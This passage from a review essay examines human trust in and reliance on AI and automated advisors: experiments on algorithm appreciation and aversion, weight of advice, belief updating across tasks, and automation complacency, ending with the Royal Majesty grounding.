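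In the loan experiment (281 participants), people judged applicants from details such as income and debts. In the X-ray experiment (268), they estimated how much of a simulated scan was bright enough to be suspicious. The chemical plant experiment (274) used images of orange and blue pixels, which stood for reactive and harmless material. Each participant made ten decisions. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, such as granting a full loan to an unemployed applicant with heavy debts.

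Participants then rated their trust from 0 to 100. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to have such an advisor judge them without anyone else involved.

| Experiment | Rating | Human expert | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Trust | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-ray | Trust | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | Trust | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| Loan | Willingness to be judged | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
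| X-ray | Willingness to be judged | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Chemical plant | Willingness to be judged | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

People trusted the human expert most in all three experiments, including the two with image tasks that suit a computer well. Trust in the AI and trust in the conventional system did not differ significantly. In a partial replication, a standard trust questionnaire gave the same results as the single rating question, so the wording of that question is unlikely to explain the pattern.

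Higher trust did not always mean higher expected accuracy. In the loan experiment, participants trusted the human advisor most, although they considered all three advisors about equally reliable. They also agreed more strongly that the human took responsibility for their actions (an average of 5.1 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for the AI). Some of the extra trust may therefore reflect the belief that a colleague will answer for a mistake. The schema concerns only how often people expect a partner to be right, so trust ratings can conflict with it even when ratings of expected accuracy do not.

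The wrong recommendation lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical plant experiments. In the loan experiment, trust fell less, from 81.5 to 77.7, and the drop was just short of statistical significance. Participants did not forgive the human more readily than the machines in any of the three experiments.

This result is weaker evidence against the schema than it looks. Rieger and colleagues told all participants that the advisor was more than 90 percent reliable. One error in ten barely contradicts that, so there was little disappointment for the schema to explain. Participants also gave their ratings only at the end, after three more correct recommendations, which may have restored some of their trust. And with about 40 people in each group that saw an error, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in forgiveness.

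The researchers also excluded 77 of the 450 people assigned to see an error. These people had copied the wrong recommendation exactly, and the researchers could not tell overtrust from inattention. The decision is understandable, but it removed those who may have trusted their advisor most, so the remaining ratings come from people who had resisted an obvious mistake at least to some extent.

### When the machine does the judging

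The preference for humans reversed when participants imagined being judged themselves. In the loan experiment, they were more willing to be assessed by either machine than by the human. In the X-ray experiment, they preferred only the conventional system and rated the AI and the human about equally low. In the chemical plant experiment, participants instead imagined living near a new storage site whose containers the advisor would check, and they preferred the AI to the human.

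Rieger and colleagues suggest that people value broad expertise and intuition in a colleague, but want consistency and freedom from personal bias in someone who judges them. This seems plausible for loans, where an applicant might fear prejudice, but is harder to apply to containers of a fictional mineral.

The two questions also differed in who made the final decision. Participants receiving advice could overrule the advisor, but the second question described an advisor that decided alone. To isolate the effect of this difference, an experimenter could ask people how they would feel about a machine that only advises the person judging them. All the averages were below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants were generally reluctant to have any of the three judge them alone. They disliked the machines less, but this does not show that they trusted them.

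### What the expert label explains

People may initially trust human experts more than machines, and machines more than novices. That would reconcile the findings of Dzindolet and colleagues, whose human aid was a fellow student, with those of Rieger and colleagues. Madhavan and Wiegmann's trust ratings already pointed to this ranking.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested this in a simulated X-ray task with an AI, a human expert and a human novice as advisors. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. Each advisor's advice was perfect at first, then included errors, then was perfect again. Trust fell and recovered in much the same way for all three.

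The label therefore explains most of the disagreement about whom people trust at the start, but not the disagreement about forgiveness, since participants in the 2023 experiment were no more lenient towards a novice than towards an AI. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues use the title phrase for a pattern in which trust in AI falls and slowly recovers just as trust in a human does, but always stays below trust in a human expert.

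The frequency of errors may account for some of the remaining conflict. Madhavan and Wiegmann found the steeper loss with advisors that were wrong 30 percent of the time, while Rieger, Roesler and Manzey used one error in ten. The measures also differ, since Dzindolet and colleagues inferred disuse partly from decisions about a reward, which also depend on people's confidence in their own ability. Researchers who study advice-taking call a similar rejection of machines after visible errors "algorithm aversion."

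### Revising expectations from one task to the next

People now use the same AI system for very different tasks, so what they learn in one may affect what they expect in another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju studied this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), with 240 adults in the United States. Each participant checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned day trips and answered questions about images, with ten trials per task. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30 percent of the time in grammar, 60 percent in travel planning and 90 percent with images. They chose these levels partly to make the tasks clearly different, and they varied the order of the tasks.

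On every trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. People with higher estimates were more likely to delegate. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how self-confidence affected delegation after controlling for beliefs about the AI. Self-confidence reduced delegation according to the abstract, but did not predict it according to the introduction.

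Participants carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those whose final estimate in one task was ten points higher started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Someone who finished grammar checking at 80 percent would therefore start the next task 12 to 16 points above someone who finished at 40 percent, although neither had seen the AI attempt the new task.

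Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational response. That standard seems too strict, because performance in one task is some evidence of the system's overall quality. Still, someone who has watched an AI answer questions about images almost perfectly will start a grammar task with too much trust in it.

Within each task, the researchers compared changes in belief with the rational calculation described above. To find out how firmly each participant held their first estimate, they asked what the participant would believe after one correct answer and what they would believe after one incorrect answer. For example, a participant might start at 70 percent and say that a correct answer would raise this to 75 and an error would lower it to 58. Those figures correspond to an n of about 5, so the rational response to a first error is a drop of about 12 points.

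Participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the calculation required. For this participant, that would mean a drop of about 6 points. People who lose all trust after one mistake would show a much larger drop. But the main estimate combines reactions to correct and incorrect answers, so participants may have reacted strongly to errors and weakly to successes. The experiment had no human partner, so it cannot show whether people revise their beliefs about a colleague any faster.

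*Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a 2006 dissertation, found that recent errors lowered trust and perceived reliability more than earlier ones did. In the rational calculation, the order of right and wrong answers makes no difference as long as the aid has not changed. In real work, though, a recent error may be a sign that the system has got worse, so giving it extra weight can be sensible.

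People also differ in their first expectations. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants who were generally inclined to trust automation started with higher estimates, as did those who knew more about AI.

### Before the first visible error

The safest conclusion from these experiments is that visible errors lower trust and correct answers gradually restore it. The belief that machines are almost perfect is less general than the schema's name suggests, because it depends on whom people compare the machine with and what they have heard about it. Work by Dzindolet and colleagues and by Madhavan and Wiegmann supports the claim that people react more harshly to errors by machines than to errors by humans, but the later experiments did not reproduce this result.

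An error lowers people's trust only if they notice it, as in the Berlin inspection task, and people who have seen only correct answers have little reason to check the next one. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, there is a 61 percent chance that its first 50 outputs will contain no errors. Someone who checks one output in five will, on average, find their first error after 500 outputs and will have missed four others by then.

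*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 percent. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much they contributed to the drop in accuracy.

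Participants in the experiments on beliefs could usually spot errors more easily than people can in most work. Biswas and colleagues showed them the correct answer after every trial, and Rieger and colleagues designed the wrong recommendations to be obvious. A radiologist may not learn for months that a scan was misread, and an inspector may never hear about a defect that left the factory. When errors stay hidden like this, experience mostly confirms whatever trust people started with. Training that exposes people to failures is one attempt to make up for this.

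Seeing an error may not be enough to improve checking. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Merritt and others in which people adjusted their trust as an aid's reliability changed, but these adjustments did not predict how well they identified its failures. People can become suspicious of a machine and still not know where to look for its errors. The risk before the first visible error also applies to human partners, perhaps more so when the partner is an expert, since participants in the study by Rieger and colleagues trusted human experts most.

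## Following advice from a machine or from a person

Advice is convenient for comparing trust in machines with trust in people, because researchers can attribute the same advice to either one and measure how far participants follow it.

Most experiments on advice use a procedure called the judge-advisor system. The participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moved:

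Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant looks at a photograph of a man and guesses that he weighs 143 pounds. The advice is 163 pounds, 20 pounds higher. If the participant's final estimate is 152 pounds, it has moved 9 of those 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. It would be 0 if the participant had kept the first estimate and 1 if they had switched to 163.

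When advice comes from one randomly chosen person, it is usually best to move about halfway from one's own estimate towards it (a weight of 0.5), because averaging two equally good guesses cancels some of the error in each. Most people move less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled data from 17,296 people and found that they moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality.

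The measure has some weaknesses. If the first estimate is already close to the advice, a tiny change produces an extreme ratio. An average of 0.45 could mean either that everyone moved a little less than halfway, or that 45 percent of people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. The weight also depends on how it is calculated. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which a human expert's advice received a weight of 0.55 in a statistical model of the final forecasts. The formula above gave 0.44, after the researchers dropped cases with a small gap between the first estimate and the advice and capped extreme values. In the statistical model, a personal AI also received 0.55 and a company's AI system 0.65, but the estimate for the expert was too imprecise to rule out a tie with the company's system.

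### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested the common belief that people distrust algorithms. They gave everyone in an experiment the same advice and changed only the description of its source.

| What participants estimated | Human source | Weight, algorithm label | Weight, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph (202 people) | Average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
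| Next week's chart positions of ten songs (215 people) | Combined forecast of 275 people | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a possible date (286 people) | Estimate by 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The same man's weight (102 people) | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In every case, people followed the advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, a pattern that Logg and colleagues call algorithm appreciation. But when 119 researchers predicted the result of the dating experiment, they expected on average that participants would give more weight to the human advice.

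Participants gave advice different weight depending on whether it was labeled as coming from a machine or from people, and the difference was about as large when the human source was a crowd as when it was a single stranger. They should have given the crowd's average much more weight, since it is usually far more accurate than one person's guess.

A follow-up with 671 people made this difference explicit. Some participants received advice from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates, and others received the estimate of one person drawn at random from the same 314. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's a weight of 0.24. The best weight is close to 1 for the combined estimate and 0.5 for one person's, so participants underused the algorithm's advice by a wider margin even though they preferred it. Algorithm appreciation, which is a preference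 for an algorithm's advice over a person's, can therefore exist without overtrust.

How people respond to advice also depends on who they are. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups made one weight estimate and three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union by July 2017. The online participants relied more on algorithmic advice, while the professionals relied little on advice from either source. With algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. The two groups differed in age and sex as well as expertise, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

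### Choosing between a model and a person

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between their own forecasts and a model's instead of adjusting an estimate. In the first of five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second saw a statistical model's forecasts and their accuracy, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus in ten further rounds.

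Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. Across the five studies, 83 percent of participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. The model was not very accurate. In the practice rounds of the first study, it missed by 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for participants. It was therefore reasonable to lose some confidence in the model, but not to prefer a forecaster with larger errors.

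People may think well of a model and still prefer their own judgement, so a choice between the two does not measure trust in the model alone. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore had 354 people in their last study choose between the model and an earlier participant. Those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model by about 0.4 points, while seeing the other person's results lowered confidence in that person by about 0.2, even though the person's errors were larger.

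This is some of the best evidence that people react more harshly to machine errors, a claim that the later X-ray and loan experiments did not support. But Dietvorst and colleagues did not show participants identical errors attributed to a machine and to a person. People also started with more confidence in the model than in the earlier participant, so their confidence in the model had further to fall. In two of the other studies, the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half the size of the participants'. Seeing the model perform reduced how often participants chose it, but by less than in the first study, which suggests that a large enough advantage in accuracy can weaken the effect. In the smaller of these two studies, the reduction was not significant among participants who had seen the model outperform them.

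Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had not seen anyone's results. 88 percent based their bonus on the algorithm's estimate when the alternative was another participant's, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own. Someone who prefers their own answer to a machine's may therefore still prefer the machine's to a colleague's.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. But many later writers have cited the 2015 paper as if algorithm aversion meant a general distrust of machines.

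### Harder tasks and worse advice

The preference for algorithmic advice may also depend on how much help people need. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked 1,500 people across three experiments to estimate the size of crowds in photographs. Participants received advice that supposedly came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from averaging the guesses of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct.

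In the first experiment, participants gave advice about 0.11 more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd. On hard pictures, the weight rose by about 0.13 for the crowd's advice and 0.17 for the algorithm's. Most of the extra reliance therefore reflected a greater need for any advice, and only about a fifth of the increase for the algorithm was specific to it. That specific part was between 0.036 and 0.038 in all three experiments. In the second experiment, where each participant received advice from both sources, people preferred the algorithm only on the hard pictures.

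Earlier studies had found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect. The results may differ because counting from a crowded photograph is hard for a person, but people don't expect it to be hard for a computer. In the University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*, Schecter describes counting as a task that people think computers will be good at. People might prefer a friend's advice on a difficult question about grief or office politics.

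The third experiment included advice that was twice the correct number. Participants gave this advice less weight than good advice, by 0.11 for the crowd and a little over 0.14 for the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues interpret this small difference as a harsher penalty for the algorithm. It could equally mean that participants were slightly better at telling good advice from bad when they thought it came from a machine.

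### Personal matters and decisions with consequences

All of these tasks have a factual answer, and none affects the participant's life beyond a small bonus. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues, covers a wider range of tasks. It combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, including the experiments by Logg and colleagues and by Dietvorst and colleagues. Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI to a human when AI seems more capable than people at the task and personal treatment seems unnecessary.

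When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, the average rating of AI would be higher than about 61 percent of the ratings of humans in the first case and about 31 percent in the second.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives results for each combination of the two conditions after the removal of eight outliers:

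| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 towards AI | 0.43 towards humans |
| AI seems less capable | 0.47 towards humans | 0.36 towards humans |

People tend to prefer AI to humans when they think it is more capable and the task doesn't need to be tailored to them. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer humans, and that preference is no stronger when both fail. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, and humans for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

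Results vary widely around the averages. Even where both conditions hold, 80 percent of new results should fall between 0.14 towards humans and 0.67 towards AI. The loan experiment of Rieger and colleagues, which found a preference for machine assessors, is probably an exception, since a loan decision is personal. The meta-analysis also compares tasks that differ in many ways besides these two conditions, so it cannot show that either condition causes the preference.

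A second meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates studies of bystanders, who judge advice without having to act on it, from studies of decision makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders rated human and AI advice about equally, but decision makers generally preferred human advice. For example, people rated health plans from an AI as highly as those from a human, but were more willing to adopt the human's plan. The preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

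Participants in weight-of-advice experiments are decision makers, so their preference for algorithms seems to contradict this. The low personal relevance of their tasks probably explains much of the difference. A wrong guess about a stranger's weight has little effect on a participant, whereas a bad health plan could do real harm. Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI, where it existed, was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, which offers some support for this distinction. For both reasons, people are likely to act on a machine's advice less readily than their favourable opinion of it suggests.

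### A chatbot and a researcher with one script

In a small experiment with a chat program, people followed the machine more than their ratings suggested. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, asked 48 people 20 multiple-choice questions about wilderness survival. Half believed their assistant was a chatbot called COCCO, and the other half believed it was a researcher called Hugo. An experimenter sent the messages in both cases and followed the same script.

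On up to ten of the questions, the assistant disputed the participant's answer, whatever it was, and offered a chance to change it. Participants gave in to the chatbot 63.7 percent of the time and to the researcher 31 percent of the time. When the assistant disagreed without offering any hint, they gave in to the chatbot 50 percent of the time and to the researcher 12.8 percent. Yet the two groups rated their assistant almost equally helpful, 6.7 and 6.8 on a ten-point scale, and did not differ significantly in how much influence they thought it had.

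The participants' messages may explain the difference. Participants sent the researcher 75 messages justifying their answers, but sent the chatbot only four. They also expressed doubt to the researcher about four times as often. Amiot and colleagues conclude that people thought harder about their answers with a human. People may also feel embarrassed to give in to another person after defending an answer, but not to give in to a chatbot.

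But the two assistants differed in more than their labels. The chatbot replied in about two seconds and the researcher in about twelve. The chatbot announced nearly every hint before giving it, which may have made the hints seem more important, while the researcher's wording was more varied and natural. Hugo's profile identified him as a member of the research team, so participants might have suspected that he was testing whether they would resist his hints. With only 24 people in each group, a few who were easily persuaded could have changed the percentages noticeably.

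Jones and colleagues found no such gap between participants who thought their human advisor was a person and those who thought it was an AI, but these participants were only guessing which it was.

### Stated trust and actual use

US adults in a recent survey said they trusted human workers more than AI agents. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 people about tasks that an AI agent might do for them, such as booking travel or managing money. Each participant rated one task from each of nine areas of life. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.41 for a human worker, 3.02 for an AI agent and 3.43 for a team of both. All participants had used AI before and most viewed it positively, so unfamiliarity or general hostility is unlikely to explain the lower figure for AI.

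Trust in the AI agent ranged from 2.49 for mental health and emotional support to 3.33 for learning, which fits the idea that people want a human for personal matters. Participants who trusted the AI more with a task also wanted it to do more of that task. Although participants trusted AI less than humans, they still wanted it to do a lot or all of the task in 41 percent of responses, and wanted it to do none in only 16 percent. The tasks were hypothetical, and Wheeler and colleagues did not ask how much work people would give to a human. The survey therefore measures a wish to delegate and cannot show whether people would give more work to an AI or to a human.

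Preferring one advisor to another can also have no visible effect on decisions. In the experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person, or received no advice. They preferred the model's advice, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Neither advisor had a detectable influence on the amount, so there was no sign that people followed the advice they preferred more closely.

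Whether people use an automated system also depends on how good the alternative seems, as Lee and Moray proposed for their plant operators. In the airline task of Logg and colleagues, the share of people who chose the algorithm differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the alternative was another participant's estimate or their own. Average confidence in the algorithm was nearly identical in the two groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 out of five respectively. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Something other than confidence in accuracy must have decided their choices, perhaps a sense of who ought to make the decision.

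Participants therefore prefer a machine's advice most reliably when they have not yet seen the machine fail, the question has a factual answer that a computer could plausibly work out, and the human alternative is a layperson or a crowd of laypeople. The forecasting experiment, in which participants gave equal weight to the personal AI and the human expert, suggests that the preference can disappear when the human is an expert.

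Knowing how accurate an advisor is also affects whose advice people follow. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reports that human advice influenced people more than AI advice when the advisors were equally reliable. This difference disappeared in a second study, where the advisors' accuracy varied and participants could see how accurate each one was. People may prefer human advice mainly when they have no better reason to choose. To find out whether staff will follow a new system, an organisation would learn more by showing them its track record and observing their decisions than by asking how much they trust it.

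## How trust in a system reduces checking of its work

Someone who has delegated a task or received advice can still check the result before using it. But checking takes attention, which they may also need for other work. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency to the way people divide their attention between an automated task and everything else they have to do. It can develop like this:

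1. A person has more to do than they can attend to at once. The automated task carries on without them, while the other tasks visibly suffer if they neglect them.
2. The system produces a run of correct outputs. Each time the person checks and finds nothing wrong, they have less reason to think the next check will be useful.
3. The person checks less often, or still looks but thinks less about what they see.
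4. The system makes an error and the person misses it. If nothing bad happens soon afterwards, the output seems to have been correct.
5. The person's trust stays high or grows, and they check even less.

Trust and reduced checking reinforce each other, because people who check less miss errors that would have lowered their trust. When they do notice a failure, they trust the system less and pay more attention to it again. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, how easily someone becomes complacent depends on their attitude to automation, the system's reliability and consistency, and their workload.

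Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it. The feedback loop may explain why, since practice with a reliable system consists mostly of watching it work correctly.

### A flight simulation with three tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures, based on two experiments with 40 people on a simulated flight task. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

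Participants did three tasks at once on a single screen. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They also supervised a program that monitored four gauges for temperature and pressure.

Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved off centre. If the program caught the fault, a red light came on and the program corrected it in four seconds. If the program missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press the right key. A correct response moved the pointer back to centre at once, and a fault that nobody caught disappeared ten seconds after it began.

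For some participants, the program caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, a reliability of 87.5 percent. For others, it caught nine, or 56.25 percent. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels from block to block. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions, and the experimenters turned the program off for the last two blocks.

In the first block, people with a constant program and people with a varying one did not differ significantly in how many of the program's missed faults they caught. In every later block, the constant-program group did significantly worse. After the fourth block, the varying-program group caught more than 80 percent of the missed faults, while the other group's rate stayed low. When the program stopped working, the constant-program group improved but did not catch up, even though they now had to monitor the gauges without its help.

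The two groups had been about equally good at spotting faults during manual practice, and they responded about equally fast. The experimenters told both groups to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also to supervise the program because it was not completely reliable. These instructions may explain why people neglected the gauges to some extent, but not why one group neglected them more.

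The groups did not differ significantly on the joystick or fuel tasks, so there was no sign that people with a constant program, who neglected the gauges, were using their attention better elsewhere.

The constant program's reliability made no significant difference. People whose program missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose program missed two. This does not fit well with the idea that a good record builds trust, which then reduces checking, because a program that misses almost half of all faults has a bad record. However, if the experimenters divided participants evenly, only six people worked at each constant reliability level, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

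Parasuraman and colleagues think consistency matters more than the level of reliability. They draw on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. A program that changes every ten minutes would keep people from settling on one view. The 1992 report contains no trust ratings, so it cannot show whether people trusted the constant program more or had simply stopped thinking about it.

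In Parasuraman and colleagues' second experiment, participants had only the gauges to supervise. They caught the program's failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant. Complacency therefore seems to have required competing work, at least in short sessions.

An earlier experiment fits this explanation. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a simulation by Thackray and Touchstone in which people controlled air traffic, some with an aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed twice in two hours. People responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, contrary to what the researchers had expected of complacent operators. They had no other task to distract them.

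Prinzel reports that in 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people missed faults in the flight simulation because they were looking away from the gauges. When the gauges were moved to the centre of the screen, people with a constantly reliable program still monitored it poorly, while those with one whose reliability varied did not. Similarly, the students in Berlin uncovered nearly the whole circuit board and still missed defects.

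*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of an operator as a network of many simple units. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability and the influence of task complexity. Complacency may therefore arise without a deliberate decision to stop checking, although the process in people could differ from the one in the simulation.

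People often automate a task so that they can attend to something else. In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants did better at the joystick task when software took over the gauges or the fuel tanks. But when the experimenters asked them afterwards about small deviations in the automated task, they had noticed only 50 percent in the joystick task, 40 percent in the gauges and 25 percent in fuel management. The experimenters had deliberately discouraged them from searching for deviations, so these figures measure what people notice in passing and are weak evidence about complacency.

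### Trust and monitoring in the pasteurisation plant

The flight simulation shows that people monitor less well under certain conditions, but not that trust is the reason. Muir and Moray examined trust and monitoring together in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Operators of their simulated pasteurisation plant monitored the automation less and used it more when they trusted it more, and they took over manual control when they distrusted it.

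The operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. An operator who sees a pump malfunction might therefore watch that pump more closely, but not the rest of the plant.

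People may monitor a system less because they trust it, or trust it because they monitor it too rarely to see its errors. If trust and monitoring form a feedback loop, both effects would occur.

Muir and Moray also found that trust starts with faith in the machine and only later depends on its dependability and predictability, and it was this finding that led later researchers to repeat their work. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust from the start. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, got the same result in two experiments, one of them with engineering students like those in the original. In both, predictability and faith became important only later.

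The 2020 thesis also differs from the original in how strongly errors affected trust. Trust fell significantly, from 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale, when the display showed the pump's rate with random errors. Errors in the pump's actual response had no significant effect on trust. Participants used the automatic mode 60 to 68 percent of the time in all nine versions of the plant, whatever errors it contained. But three of the 12 students let the plant crash and were left out of the analysis, and with only nine people left, the study could have missed fairly large effects.

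These results do not bear on the link between trust and monitoring, because the thesis lists measures of trust, production, adjustments to the pump and time in automatic mode, but none of monitoring. The order in which trust develops failed to replicate. For this simulation, the evidence that people who trust a machine more monitor it less still comes from the original experiments.

An experiment with drivers gives better evidence that trust comes before inattention. Lee describes a study in which Körber and colleagues gave some drivers introductory information that encouraged them to trust an automated driving system. Those drivers then paid less attention than drivers who had not been encouraged. Because the information came before the drive, inattention cannot have caused the difference in trust. But the drivers may have taken the encouragement as a hint that they did not need to watch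 closely.

### When skipping a check is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers had been identifying complacency. Someone responsible for several things cannot watch one of them all the time, and a very reliable system needs only an occasional look, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show that someone is complacent, a researcher has to work out how often that person should have checked, and then show that they checked less often.

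A simple rule gives such a standard. Checking an output is worthwhile if:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the probability that a check catches the error, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose an office worker uses an AI system that gets 2 percent of invoices wrong. A check catches 80 percent of errors and takes $5 worth of time, and an uncaught error costs $500. Checking an invoice therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500, or $8, which is more than the $5 it takes. But a worker who believes the system gets only 0.5 percent of invoices wrong will expect to save $2 and skip the check. The break-even error rate is 1.25 percent, so a worker who believes the rate is lower than that will skip the check even if the actual rate is higher.

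Without any checks, errors cost an average of $10 per invoice. Checking every invoice reduces the average cost to $7, with $5 for the check and $2 for the errors it misses. The worker's overtrust therefore costs $3 per invoice.

The worker may take a long time to discover the mistake. Each check has a 1.6 percent chance of turning up an error, so a worker who checked 50 invoices would have a 45 percent chance of finding no errors. They might reasonably conclude that the system was better than they had thought and stop checking. A worker who never checks learns of errors only when customers report them.

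The value of a check also depends on how carefully the worker does it. If they only glance at each invoice and catch 40 percent of errors, a check saves an average of $4. If the glance still takes $5 worth of time, the worker would do better to check properly or not at all. The Berlin students who worked after the robot took about as long as those who worked alone but found fewer of the critical defects. Working after a partner can therefore make a check less valuable without making it quicker.

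The rule doesn't account for what workers learn about the system from each check. This information is most useful when the system is new or may have changed, so people should check somewhat more in those cases than the rule suggests.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a standard of this kind to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. In earlier data, people who worked with constant, highly reliable automation used a strategy with a higher penalty, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. If growing confidence had made them careless, their monitoring should have become less efficient. People may therefore monitor poorly because they have not yet learned how to divide their attention well.

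This reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that every missed fault shows complacency, but its conclusion depends on how the model sets the costs. In the model, the best strategy does not depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas in the invoice example a less reliable system should be checked more often. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, the gap between people with constant and varying programs also grew over the 12 blocks, which fits complacency better than slow learning.

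### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* could have prevented its grounding with a check that would have taken very little effort. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the accident. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran onto a shoal near Nantucket the following night with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

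According to the NTSB, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted slowly west-southwest for more than 30 hours, rather than the 24 that Lee and See mention, and ran aground about 17 miles from its supposed position.

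The receiver gave little warning. It chirped for one second and then showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches across. The officers knew what these letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. Nobody had connected an external alarm, although the receiver had a switch for one.

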